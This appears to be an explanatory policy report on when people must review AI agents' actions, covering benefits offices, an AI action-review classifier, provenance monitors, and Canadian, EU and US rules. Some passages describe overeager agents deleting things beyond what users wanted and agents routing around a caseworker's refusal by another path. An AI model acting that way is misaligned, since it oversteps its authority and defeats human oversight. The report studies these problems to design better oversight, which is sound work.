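Anthropic now offers an auto mode in Claude Code, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of a human. The classifier examines each action that could do real damage and blocks those the user has not authorized. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want a persuasive explanation to affect the result.

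In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the system blocked 0.4 percent of the benign ones. It caught 83 percent of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. These results look better than those of any group of people in the two experiments, although the tasks were different.

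The classifier's 83 percent catch rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true share of missed actions could be from about 8 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had noticed every one. Nobody knows how often the classifier misses errors that people also miss. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

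Those results are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. Yan used the later Claude Sonnet 5 to choose which actions people should see, and it picked out all seven cases of overreach. The people who reviewed those cases approved 46 percent of them. Without human review, the software would have blocked more overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

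An office can divide the work between software and people. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. It reduced test runs with unauthorized actions from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. The monitor also blocked actions when it lacked the records to decide, so legitimate task completion fell to about 77 percent when the researchers removed some of the records. They suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

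In the benefits office, software could check whether a debt is under appeal. A caseworker would be more useful when records conflict or the outcome depends on whether a recipient's explanation is believable.

### One person, several agents

Reviewers' attention is limited, so an office also has to decide which request a person should answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search existing records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. Searching takes time and may fail. The person is not always available and answers at most one question at a time, and the model penalizes every delay.

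In one of their examples, the agents have no other work to do.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because delaying it causes the greatest loss. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which lowers the expected total loss from 7.65 to 7.36. The agent handling A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the person can turn to C sooner. Because a new task can change the best order for the others, no method of scoring each task separately will always give the right order.

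Ranking tasks one at a time still works if only the reviewer can answer the questions and the agents have nothing else to do. The reviewer should then start with the task whose delay would do the most harm. Many proposed pauses fit this description, so an office can reasonably rank them this way. But if an agent is still waiting for an employer's wage records, it should keep trying to get them, and withdraw its request if they settle the case.

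An agent with other work to do should often ask for help earlier, since it can keep working while it waits. The benefits agent could ask a caseworker about an unclear document at the start of a case and compare wage records until the caseworker replies. An office that judges its agent by how rarely it asks for help would discourage it from asking early.

The model covers requests for information, not approvals, and assumes that the person's answers are always correct. A tired caseworker may approve a pause that should have been rejected, so the order of the queue matters less when the queue is too long to review carefully.

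### Time, information and authority to refuse

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) list what staff need to oversee such systems effectively, starting with time. They recommend that agencies add staff as the number of automated decisions grows, and be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the people to oversee it. If a shortage of reviewers delays decisions, they suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favor. For a proposed pause in payments, this would mean the payments continue until a caseworker has looked at the case.

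Staff also need the original records, not only the AI's summary, and should know which factors affected the result and what mistakes the system tends to make. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which wrong advice swayed people less if they saw it after making their own judgment. An office could therefore hide the agent's recommendation until the caseworker has read the file and entered a decision. This would slow each review, so it may be worthwhile only for actions such as clawbacks, where a mistake does the most harm.

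Reviewers must be able to reject the system's result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask whether staff may overrule the system completely or only adjust its result within a margin, and whether they must justify disagreeing. Michigan's consultant, for example, would have required examiners to get a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS. Agencies can also discourage staff from overruling the system by rewarding them for speed.

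A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the same result another way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a person denies a request. If a caseworker refuses to let the agent pause a payment, the agent should not be able to pause it by marking the recipient's address as invalid. Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, and stops it after three denials in a row or 20 in total. An office could go further and lock the payment against any change by the agent once the caseworker refuses.

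Managers should track how often caseworkers overrule the agent. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend investigating any sudden drop in that rate. The agent may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. If caseworkers keep correcting the same mistake, someone with more authority should fix the system.

### Whether required review gives false comfort

Ben Green argued in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that they often cannot. Requiring human review may then make a faulty system seem safe and let the agency and its vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

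The radiologists' results support Green's argument, and so does the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials reviewed the high-risk files by hand. The Colorado trial is partial evidence against it, because the adjudicators improved the model's drafts, though they worked under favorable conditions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green and accept that human review is limited, but they still consider it necessary, alongside other safeguards and public involvement in deciding whether to use AI at all.

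Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give a different reason for keeping people involved. They argue that users' instructions are rarely precise, and that only the user knows what was meant when they leave something out. All 21 agent products they examined relied on people in some way, and 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They add that current methods work badly because people get too many requests.

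This argument is strong when someone supervises their own agent, as in Yan's experiment, but weaker for a benefits office. Whether a recipient still qualifies depends on the law and the facts, not on what the caseworker wants, and the recipient may know the facts better than the caseworker.

An office can meet Green's demand for evidence by measuring its own catch rate. Over several months, it could mix 50 proposed pauses that it knows to be wrong into 5,000 real ones, and make sure that none of the 50 takes effect. Using so few test cases keeps errors about as rare as usual, so the caseworkers are not unusually alert. If they stop 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, and the true rate is probably between about 45 and 74 percent. With the other figures in the worked example, the review threshold would be between 3.0 and 4.9 percent. An agent that is wrong in 5 percent of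 cases is above that range, so the office could choose prior review without a more precise estimate.

The test cases must resemble the agent's real errors, including those that leave no trace in the file. If a third of the real errors can't be detected from the file, a caseworker who catches 60 percent of the rest catches 40 percent overall. The threshold then rises to about 5.6 percent, so having a caseworker read every file would no longer be worth its cost for this agent.

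## Which existing rules decide when a person must review?

A law may require a benefits office to have a caseworker review a decision even if the office calculates that the review isn't worth its cost. Such laws rarely depend on how likely a decision is to be wrong. Some apply to any decision of a certain type, others only after a bad result or only if the affected person asks. Canada's federal government comes closest to the threshold formula. It scores each automated system, and a person must make the final decision if the score is high enough.

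### Canada's impact score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess an automated system and publish the results before using it. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where decisions have little impact and their effects are usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, where the effects are often irreversible and permanent. A department may fully automate decisions at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and staff must also take part at set points earlier in the process.

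The Secretariat kept that dividing line in its proposed amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and added that staff can override the software at every level. Its scoring instructions, updated in May 2026, still tie the extent of human involvement to the level.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Level III starts at 51 percent of the maximum, or about 86 points. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the impact up to 52. The impact questions include how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

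Severe harm is therefore not enough to require a human decision. A system with the maximum score for its impact, the type of decision and the project's general risks would have 82 points, or 49 percent, and stay at Level II. A system that stops benefits would normally score more, but the extra points would be for using personal data, not for the harm.

A department can also lower its score by taking precautions, such as consulting experts and keeping an audit trail. If it earns at least 80 percent of the points available for these, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would fall from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The precautions may be valuable, but a department can earn the deduction without showing that the system is seldom wrong. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring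 answer when they do not know the right one, so a department that has investigated less may get a lower score.

The directive covers more than fully automatic decisions. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that estimates the probability of fraud or recommends denying a benefit, even if an officer decides. It excludes software that only performs calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age. An agency could misuse this exception. Michigan, for example, might have called its wage averaging a calculation, although the average replaced a judgment about whether someone had worked in a particular week. The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes.

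AI agents have no separate threshold. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments considering agents to ask whether the directive applies.

### An unemployment model that scored 30 points

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. When new information arrives about an unemployment insurance claim, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and more than 1.7 million did during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases with no predicted change and have officers concentrate on the others.

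The model scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so no person had to be directly involved. The department had answered that the stakes were not very high and that the effects would be brief and reversible. Where the form required reasons, the department repeated a paragraph about reducing the backlog, which explains how the model helps the office but not how an error would affect a claimant.

The department also wrote that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%." If this means 10 percent of closed claims needed a change, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 benefits wrong, some of them too low. If it means the model finds 90 percent of the claims that need no change, the figure doesn't show how many closed claims were wrong. The score would have been the same under either reading, because none of the scored questions concerned the error rate.

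Level I may still be reasonable. The model handles only old or inactive claims, and a wrong closure leaves a benefit unchanged instead of stopping a payment. Staff also check random cases and redo the calculation if a claimant inquires. But Level I did not require notice at the time, so a claimant who was owed money might not have known to ask.

### Decisions made solely by software

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit does. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A legislature can therefore let a benefits office automate the whole decision.

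An office can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. Under European regulators' guidance, as explained by the privacy software company Sourcepoint, that person must consider other factors as well as the software's recommendation. A token review does not count. The Dutch regulator's own guidance, published in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors and not just the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

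If a caseworker genuinely reviews the agent's proposal before a payment stops, the recipient has no right under Article 22 to have a second person review the decision afterwards. The recipient is better off with the earlier review only if the caseworker catches many of the agent's errors.

Article 22 can apply before the final step. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Chief Judge Sutton took nearly the opposite view of MiDAS's fraud findings, calling them an internal red flag.

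Unlike the Due Process Clause, the GDPR also binds private companies. Dastra, a privacy compliance company, reports that regulators fined Uber €824.99 million in 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without real human intervention. The fine was about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, organizations now have more freedom to automate decisions if they tell people about it and let them ask for human intervention and contest the result. Many decisions therefore need human review only when the affected person asks for it. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an office that decides disability claims has less freedom to automate than one that decides unemployment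 claims.

British organizations still have to provide a genuine review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, describes the standard as "timely, meaningful, and competent." The national regulator issued draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026.

### Duties to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how companies build a system more than which decisions a person must check. High-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, must let people understand the system's limits, override its results and stop it. The oversight has to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. Article 14 requires a check before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must confirm the match.

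These duties are not yet in force, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, already recommends a similar approach. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

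US federal agencies have comparable duties under memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memo if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, for instance on someone's access to government services. Agencies had a year to test such AI, assess its impact, train staff and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

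The memo lets each agency decide what oversight is suitable, so it does not settle whether review comes before or after an action. It would cover the Social Security Administration if the agency used AI to end benefits like George Eldridge's. It does not directly bind the state offices that run unemployment insurance and food aid.

### Review for people who ask

A new Colorado law gives people a right to human review after a bad result. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, replacing a broader state AI act. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

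Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, public benefits and several other matters. If software materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the software's role and the person's rights, so a benefits recipient might receive the explanation a month after payments stopped. The person can then ask for human review, which the organization must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable."

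The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not defer to the software by default. The right also applies if the software only made a recommendation that affected the outcome, so an office could not avoid the right by having a caseworker approve each proposal first, as it could under Article 22.

The law has gaps that matter for benefits. It excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so it might not cover an agent's decision to stop a payment over suspected fraud, though it would cover a decision to stop one because the recipient's income rose. It binds any "person doing business in Colorado," which fits a private contractor better than a state agency, even though the law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by the start of 2027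 and could clarify some of this.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so people cannot sue under it. Until 2030, he must usually give an organization 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

From January 1, 2027, California's rules will require businesses to let people object before a decision. Businesses must tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to opt out, with several exceptions (Lowenstein Sandler, 2025). A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Unlike Colorado's law, California's rules do not cover public benefits.

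### Civil servants and Michigan's food-aid cases

For American benefits offices, older staffing rules may matter more than any AI law. Federal law requires states to use merit staff for certain decisions in programs such as food aid and unemployment insurance. Merit staff are public employees whom the state hires and promotes for their ability, and who are protected from political pressure. Under the food-aid regulations, volunteers and other people outside the state agency may not certify applicants or conduct their eligibility interviews.

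These rules settle who may decide a case, but officials wrote them with contractors and political appointees in mind. It is unclear how much of the decision they allow software to make. States have long used software to calculate benefits, and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, allows some renewals without a caseworker handling the file. A state could argue that its AI agent is just a more capable version of these tools. The federal government could answer that an agent that interprets evidence and finds someone ineligible is doing work reserved for merit staff. If the federal government's view prevailed, the state could have to rebuild its process or lose some federal funding.

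Michigan has chosen the safer design. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told legislators that the department had begun using AI to read food-aid cases before payments go out. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI and flags discrepancies, while eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The department could previously review only a small number of cases by hand, but it now plans to scan every case and send staff the ones most likely to contain a payment error.

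This is similar to using a review threshold, but the department's definition of an error differs from the formula's. A 2025 federal law requires states to pay part of the cost of food aid based on their payment error rate. That rate does not include wrongly rejected applicants, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by Route Fifty. A department that adjusted its tool to reduce the rate would have little reason to look for families it had wrongly turned away.

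The choice of target also determines which families get the most scrutiny. Knezek said households of one or two people account for the most errors and larger households for the largest errors in dollars. He also said the tool could identify the cases most likely to involve fraud, although MiDAS had shown the danger of treating overpayments as fraud.

The department said it tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review, which is less specific than saying an AI system will read the case. Michele Gilman, the law professor who wrote about MiDAS, asked how well the department had tested the tool. She also told the outlet that the Constitution entitles people to human review "at some point," which leaves open whether that review must come before the loss.

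The food-aid program's ordinary rules are clearer on timing. A state must generally give a household at least ten days' notice before cutting or stopping its benefits, and the benefits continue if the household asks for a hearing in time. Review still depends on a request, as in Colorado, but a household that asks in time gets the review before losing any benefits.

### One proposal under three rules

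Suppose the benefits office's agent proposes to stop a payment because wage records suggest that the recipient has a new job. The table shows how Canada's directive, the GDPR and Colorado's law would treat the proposal if each applied to the office, and how each handles the *Mathews* factors.

| | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system scores 51 percent or more | Software alone makes a significant decision | The person loses the benefit and asks for review |
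| Timing of review | Before the payment stops | Before it stops, unless a law allows full automation | After it stops |
| Private interest | Graded, including reversibility | Significant or not | Adverse outcome or not |
| Risk of erroneous deprivation | No measured error rate | Not considered | Not considered |
| Value of a safeguard | Assumed | Review must be meaningful | Reviewer must weigh evidence and not defer |
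| Government interest | No cost of review | Considered only if a law allows full automation | Review only if commercially reasonable |

All three rules treat the loss of a benefit as more serious than a routine reminder, and all three call for a reviewer who can reject the agent's result. None makes review depend on how often the agent is wrong or on the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. The rules would therefore treat an agent that is wrong in 1 percent of cases the same as one wrong in 20 percent.

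In the earlier example, about 50 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong. The threshold formula would send only the 200 doubtful ones to a caseworker. Canada's directive would require a person to decide all 1,000 if the system were at Level III, and none if it were at Level II. In Colorado, a person would review a case if the recipient asked. If 15 of the 50 people with wrong decisions asked for review and the reviewer caught 60 percent of the errors, nine would get their benefits back after a period without them. At the same rate, reviewing every proposal before it took effect would have kept 30 people from losing their benefits.

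Lawmakers have some reason to leave the error rate out of a rule. They cannot know it when they write the rule, and the office that measures it may benefit from a low figure. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a person signed off on a decision than whether the chance of error was below 3.7 percent.

An office can follow these rules and still use the formula for the choices the rules leave open. In Colorado, it could have a caseworker check the 200 doubtful proposals before any payment stopped, then offer review to anyone who asked. At Canada's Level III, the caseworker would also have to review the other 800, but the office could allow more time for the doubtful ones.

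## Should some decisions always go to a person, whatever the balance says?

Under the threshold formula, the benefits office would let its agent make 800 of every 1,000 pauses without human review, because each has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Some legal scholars would object even if that figure were correct, because they think a person who loses something important is owed a human decision, whether or not the human decides more accurately. Others think such a right would make decisions slower and worse.

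### Dignity and equality

Jerry Mashaw urged agencies in 1974 to manage the accuracy of their decisions. But in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), he criticized the Court for considering little beyond how to prevent mistakes at a reasonable cost. He wrote that the three *Mathews* factors emphasize technique at the expense of values, and he wanted judges to also consider other values behind due process, including dignity and equality.

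Suppose the benefits office stops payments to two people who no longer qualify. One gets a form letter, while the other talks to a caseworker who listens and explains the rule. Both decisions are correct, so the risk of error is the same, but most people would say the office treated the second person better. A process can also be unequal. If people can only reply in writing, the average error rate may be low while most of the errors fall on people who write poorly. The threshold formula doesn't account for this, because it adds up losses regardless of who bears them.

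A designer could try to include dignity in the formula. Let v be what it is worth to a recipient to be heard, even if the result stays the same. The review threshold becomes:

p* = (c + w + f·B − v) / (d·L + f·B)

With the figures from the worked example, a value of $20 lowers the threshold from 3.7 to 2.1 percent. At $45 the threshold reaches zero, so every pause goes to a person.

But v counts only if the recipient is heard. A caseworker who reads a file and clicks "approve" does nothing for the recipient's dignity. A conversation takes longer, and if it raised the cost of staff time from $30 to $100, the threshold would be about 5.8 percent even with v at $45. The office would then hold fewer conversations than it now does file reviews, unless talking to people also helped caseworkers catch more errors. Someone who thinks dignity can't be given a dollar value will reject the whole calculation,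 which is close to Mashaw's complaint about technique.

### The case for a human judge

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Pasquale (2021) argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their side, have a human decide, receive an explanation, and appeal. He acknowledges that no top court has ruled on whether the decision maker must be human.

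One of Pasquale's reasons comes from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged in the same way. An official who ends someone's benefits could one day need benefits too, but an AI system could not, and Pasquale adds that it cannot know what it is like to lose them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related point about moral and emotional judgment, arguing that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision.

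Pasquale would not let people waive these rights. He imagines a state that offers disability recipients an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and end their benefits, with no appeal, when it classifies them as fit for work. A recipient short of money might well accept. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce the bargain, because people in need should not have to sell basic protections.

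The exception for "trivial or routine" cases weakens Pasquale's position. A pause can be routine for an office that makes thousands of them and still leave a family unable to pay its rent. Deciding which pauses qualify for the exception requires weighing the harm against the burden on the office, which is much of what *Mathews* already requires.

The need for empathy also doesn't settle who should decide. An office could have a caseworker call each recipient, explain the proposed pause and listen to the answer, but leave the decision to the agent. Recipients would get human contact without the risk of the caseworker deciding wrongly. But a caller who can only sympathize may make people angrier. The caller should at least be able to delay the pause until someone has checked what the recipient said.

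*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes a middle position. Any rule drawn from past cases will fit some people badly, so the paper proposes judging such a rule by how far it takes the individual into account, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. A benefits office could apply this by sending unusual cases to a caseworker even when the agent reports high confidence, since the agent may have seen few similar cases.

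### Huq's doubts

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds that none of the main arguments for the right justifies it in general. On accuracy, he argues that software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective model for finding defective water pipes after community pressure. The city relied on human decisions instead and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

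Huq also doubts that people always treat applicants with more dignity than machines do. Someone applying in a busy office may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes the applicant. Some people might prefer a machine that does not judge them.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that this was wrong, but asks who else would use a right to human review. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones.

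Suppose the agent makes 1,000 pauses, of which 50 are wrong. People appeal 20 of the wrong pauses and 100 of the right ones. If the reviewer reverses 60 percent of the wrong pauses appealed and 15 percent of the right ones, the appeals correct 12 errors and create 15. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 53, which is the kind of increase Huq warns about.

But some errors do more harm than others. If each correction spares a recipient $1,000 in further losses and each mistaken reversal costs the office $200, the appeals prevent $12,000 in losses and cause $3,000. The reviewer's time costs another $3,600, so the appeals are still worth having. The result could be different in a bail case, because a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime.

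Huq's evidence comes mostly from criminal justice. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Studies also found that probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. These results are a good reason to distrust human hunches about who will commit a crime, but they are less relevant to mistakes like the one in Taylor's case, which a person could find by checking a record.

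Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," which people could enforce in court. He makes an exception for decisions that depend on moral reasoning or on what caused something, because the software he studied was poorly suited to them. He was writing about predictive models, before AI agents could read a recipient's letter and respond to it. That ability weakens the argument that people need a human decision maker to have their explanation considered, though an agent may still weigh the explanation incorrectly.

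### A person who signs the machine's draft

Even a strict right to a human decision may change little if software prepares the decision first. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in unemployment appeals. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if they agreed, sign and issue it as the decision. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

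The referee formally decides every case, but a referee who disagrees with the tool triggers an investigation instead of finishing the case. Even if the department investigates only to improve the tool, a referee with a full schedule has a reason to agree. The department could reduce this pressure by investigating a random sample of agreements too. It would also need to check the transcripts, because a referee who reads only an inaccurate transcript may not notice what is missing.

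A signature is worth even less if nobody can check how the software reached its result, as with the Houston teachers' scores, because the referee cannot correct a mistake they cannot see. One answer is to allow only interpretable models, which show the factors they used and how much weight each had, for such decisions. This would rule out most AI agents built on language models. A less drastic answer is to have the referee decide and write the reasons without seeing the draft, but that would save little time.

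### What an opt-out costs other people

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) object that a single set of rights for every use of AI ignores how much the uses differ in risk. They rank uses in an unemployment office by their likely influence on the outcome. At the low end, software turns scanned forms into text. Further along, it groups similar cases, flags suspicious claims or drafts a preliminary decision. At the high end, it decides claims on its own.

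They warn that an absolute right to opt out could hurt people who do not use it. If checking a form for blank answers counts as AI review and many applicants refuse it, the office has to run two systems. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month, a fifth of the applicants opt out, and each of their claims takes an extra half hour. The office then has 1,000 more hours of work a month, enough for about six full-time employees, and everyone else waits longer. The wait can be serious. Unemployment offices paid 97 percent of claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60 percent when applications surged.

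Few people would insist that a human look for blank answers, so this is an easy case for Martin and colleagues. They also accept that extensive safeguards may suit a system like Michigan's, which decided on its own. The disagreement is about systems between these two, where a flag or a draft can influence an official who is nominally free to ignore it. Martin and colleagues propose that scrutiny increase with the system's autonomy and that staff regularly check a random sample of its results.

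The same AI agent might send reminders and seize tax refunds, and these actions belong at different points on this spectrum. An office should therefore apply the idea to each type of action rather than to the agent as a whole.

### People who never answer

Both *Goldberg* and *Mathews* assumed that people would use a chance to contest a decision. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer argue in *The New Due Process* (2026) that this assumption is no longer realistic in much of American civil justice. About nine in ten people sued over a debt never answer, and some 70 percent of debt lawsuits end in a default judgment, which the creditor wins because the other side did not respond. In eviction cases, 40 to 50 percent of tenants do not respond or appear.

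Some of these people owe the money and would gain nothing by answering. Others never received proper notice or could not work out what to do. Since 2015, staff attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court have checked certain default judgments before the court enters them. Even after that check, more than 10 percent had legal defects that should have blocked the judgment or substantially reduced it. Another 30 percent had problems that required the creditor to refile or amend the request. The court receives about 30,000 requests a year, and the attorneys have only a few minutes for each.

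Marcus and colleagues would keep the hearing but stop relying on the parties to find every mistake. Judges would ask the questions a person without a lawyer would not think to ask, and courts would monitor their own errors. Marcus and colleagues cite *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) in support. In that case, South Carolina jailed a father for 12 months over unpaid child support, and nobody had told him that the case depended on whether he could afford to pay. The Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it held that the state needed other safeguards, such as a form for reporting his finances and a clear finding that he could pay.

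If an office lets its agent act first and corrects mistakes on appeal, it will correct few of them if few people appeal, and more actions will need prior review. The danger is smaller when the agent stops a monthly payment, because people notice, than when it collects an old debt from someone who has moved.

The reviewer in such cases does not have to be human. Researchers working with the Los Angeles court have built an AI tool that checks whether creditors filed the documents the law requires, and the court began using it in live cases in the summer of 2026. Marcus and colleagues think it may eventually make the staff check unnecessary. If it catches more defects than a hurried attorney does, a rule that only people may do this check would hurt the defendants it was meant to protect. But the tool only checks whether the required documents were filed, and a complete set does not prove that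 the defendant received notice of the lawsuit.

One objection to the proposal is that a judge who points out a tenant's best defense may seem to take sides. This is less of a problem for a benefits office, whose job is to pay the people who qualify rather than to settle a dispute between two parties.

### Who chooses the weights

Justice Black complained in *Goldberg* that weighing interests gave no guidance for the next case, and lawyers have since made similar complaints about *Mathews*. Marcus and colleagues, who want courts to use the test more, admit that it often cannot settle a close question. For example, New York judges must question a tenant who has no lawyer before approving an eviction settlement. New Jersey goes further and has specialized staff attorneys manage mediation and gather information. New Jersey's method may protect tenants better, but it probably costs much more,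 and the *Mathews* factors do not show whether the extra protection is worth the money.

The threshold formula has the same weakness, although its results look precise. Suppose an office wants to avoid reviewing the pauses of an agent that is wrong in 5 percent of cases. The office could assume that it later corrects 90 percent of wrong pauses instead of 80 percent. The estimated harm would fall from $2,000 to $1,400 and the threshold would rise to 5.3 percent, so the agent could act alone even though nothing about it or the recipients had changed.

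The office can measure some of these figures, including the share of mistakes it later corrects, but the managers who pay for the reviewers should not do the measuring. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that courts encourage this by deferring to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards.

Measurement cannot show how much a dollar lost by a poor family should count against a dollar of public money, or how much being heard is worth. These are political choices, so elected officials, or an agency acting through a public process, should make and publish them before anyone calculates which actions can skip human review. Recipients should have a say because they know about burdens the office does not see. Publishing the weights lets people object to any that are unfair.

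The weights should also change when circumstances do. Parkin argues in *Adaptable Due Process* that automated decisions and cuts to legal aid have weakened the hearings that *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients, so courts may need to reweigh the factors. A fixed rule is harder to manipulate than a balancing test, but also harder to update.

### When a private company wants to act

The Due Process Clause does not bind private companies, so it may seem odd to use its balancing test for a bank's or a retailer's AI agent. The test's third factor, the government interest, does not fit a company. The Supreme Court dealt with part of this problem in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a dispute between two private individuals.

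John DiGiovanni sued Brian Doehr for assault and asked a Connecticut court to attach Doehr's house to secure $75,000 in case DiGiovanni won. State law let a judge approve this without first giving Doehr notice or a hearing. DiGiovanni's evidence was an affidavit of five one-sentence paragraphs. Doehr could go on living in the house, but the attachment made it harder to sell or borrow against.

The Court held that the procedure violated due process. It kept the first two *Mathews* factors but changed the third to focus mainly on the interest of the person seeking the property, and less on the government's interest in avoiding extra procedure. DiGiovanni's interest was weak because he had no existing claim to the house and had not shown that Doehr was about to sell it or hide his assets.

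The Due Process Clause applied in *Doehr* because DiGiovanni used a state court and a state law to attach the house. A lender whose AI agent asks a court to garnish wages is in a similar position. *Doehr* does not extend to private conduct, such as a payment company freezing a customer's balance under its own terms.

A company that uses the test voluntarily can still follow the revised third factor by counting its own interest in acting quickly only when it has evidence for that interest. Suppose its agent proposes to freeze an account, with the same costs and catch rate as in the worked example. If the company has good reason to think the money will disappear during a review, the expected cost of delay might be $100 instead of $5, and the threshold would rise from 3.7 to about 12 percent. A general fear that some customers are dishonest would not justify the $100 estimate.

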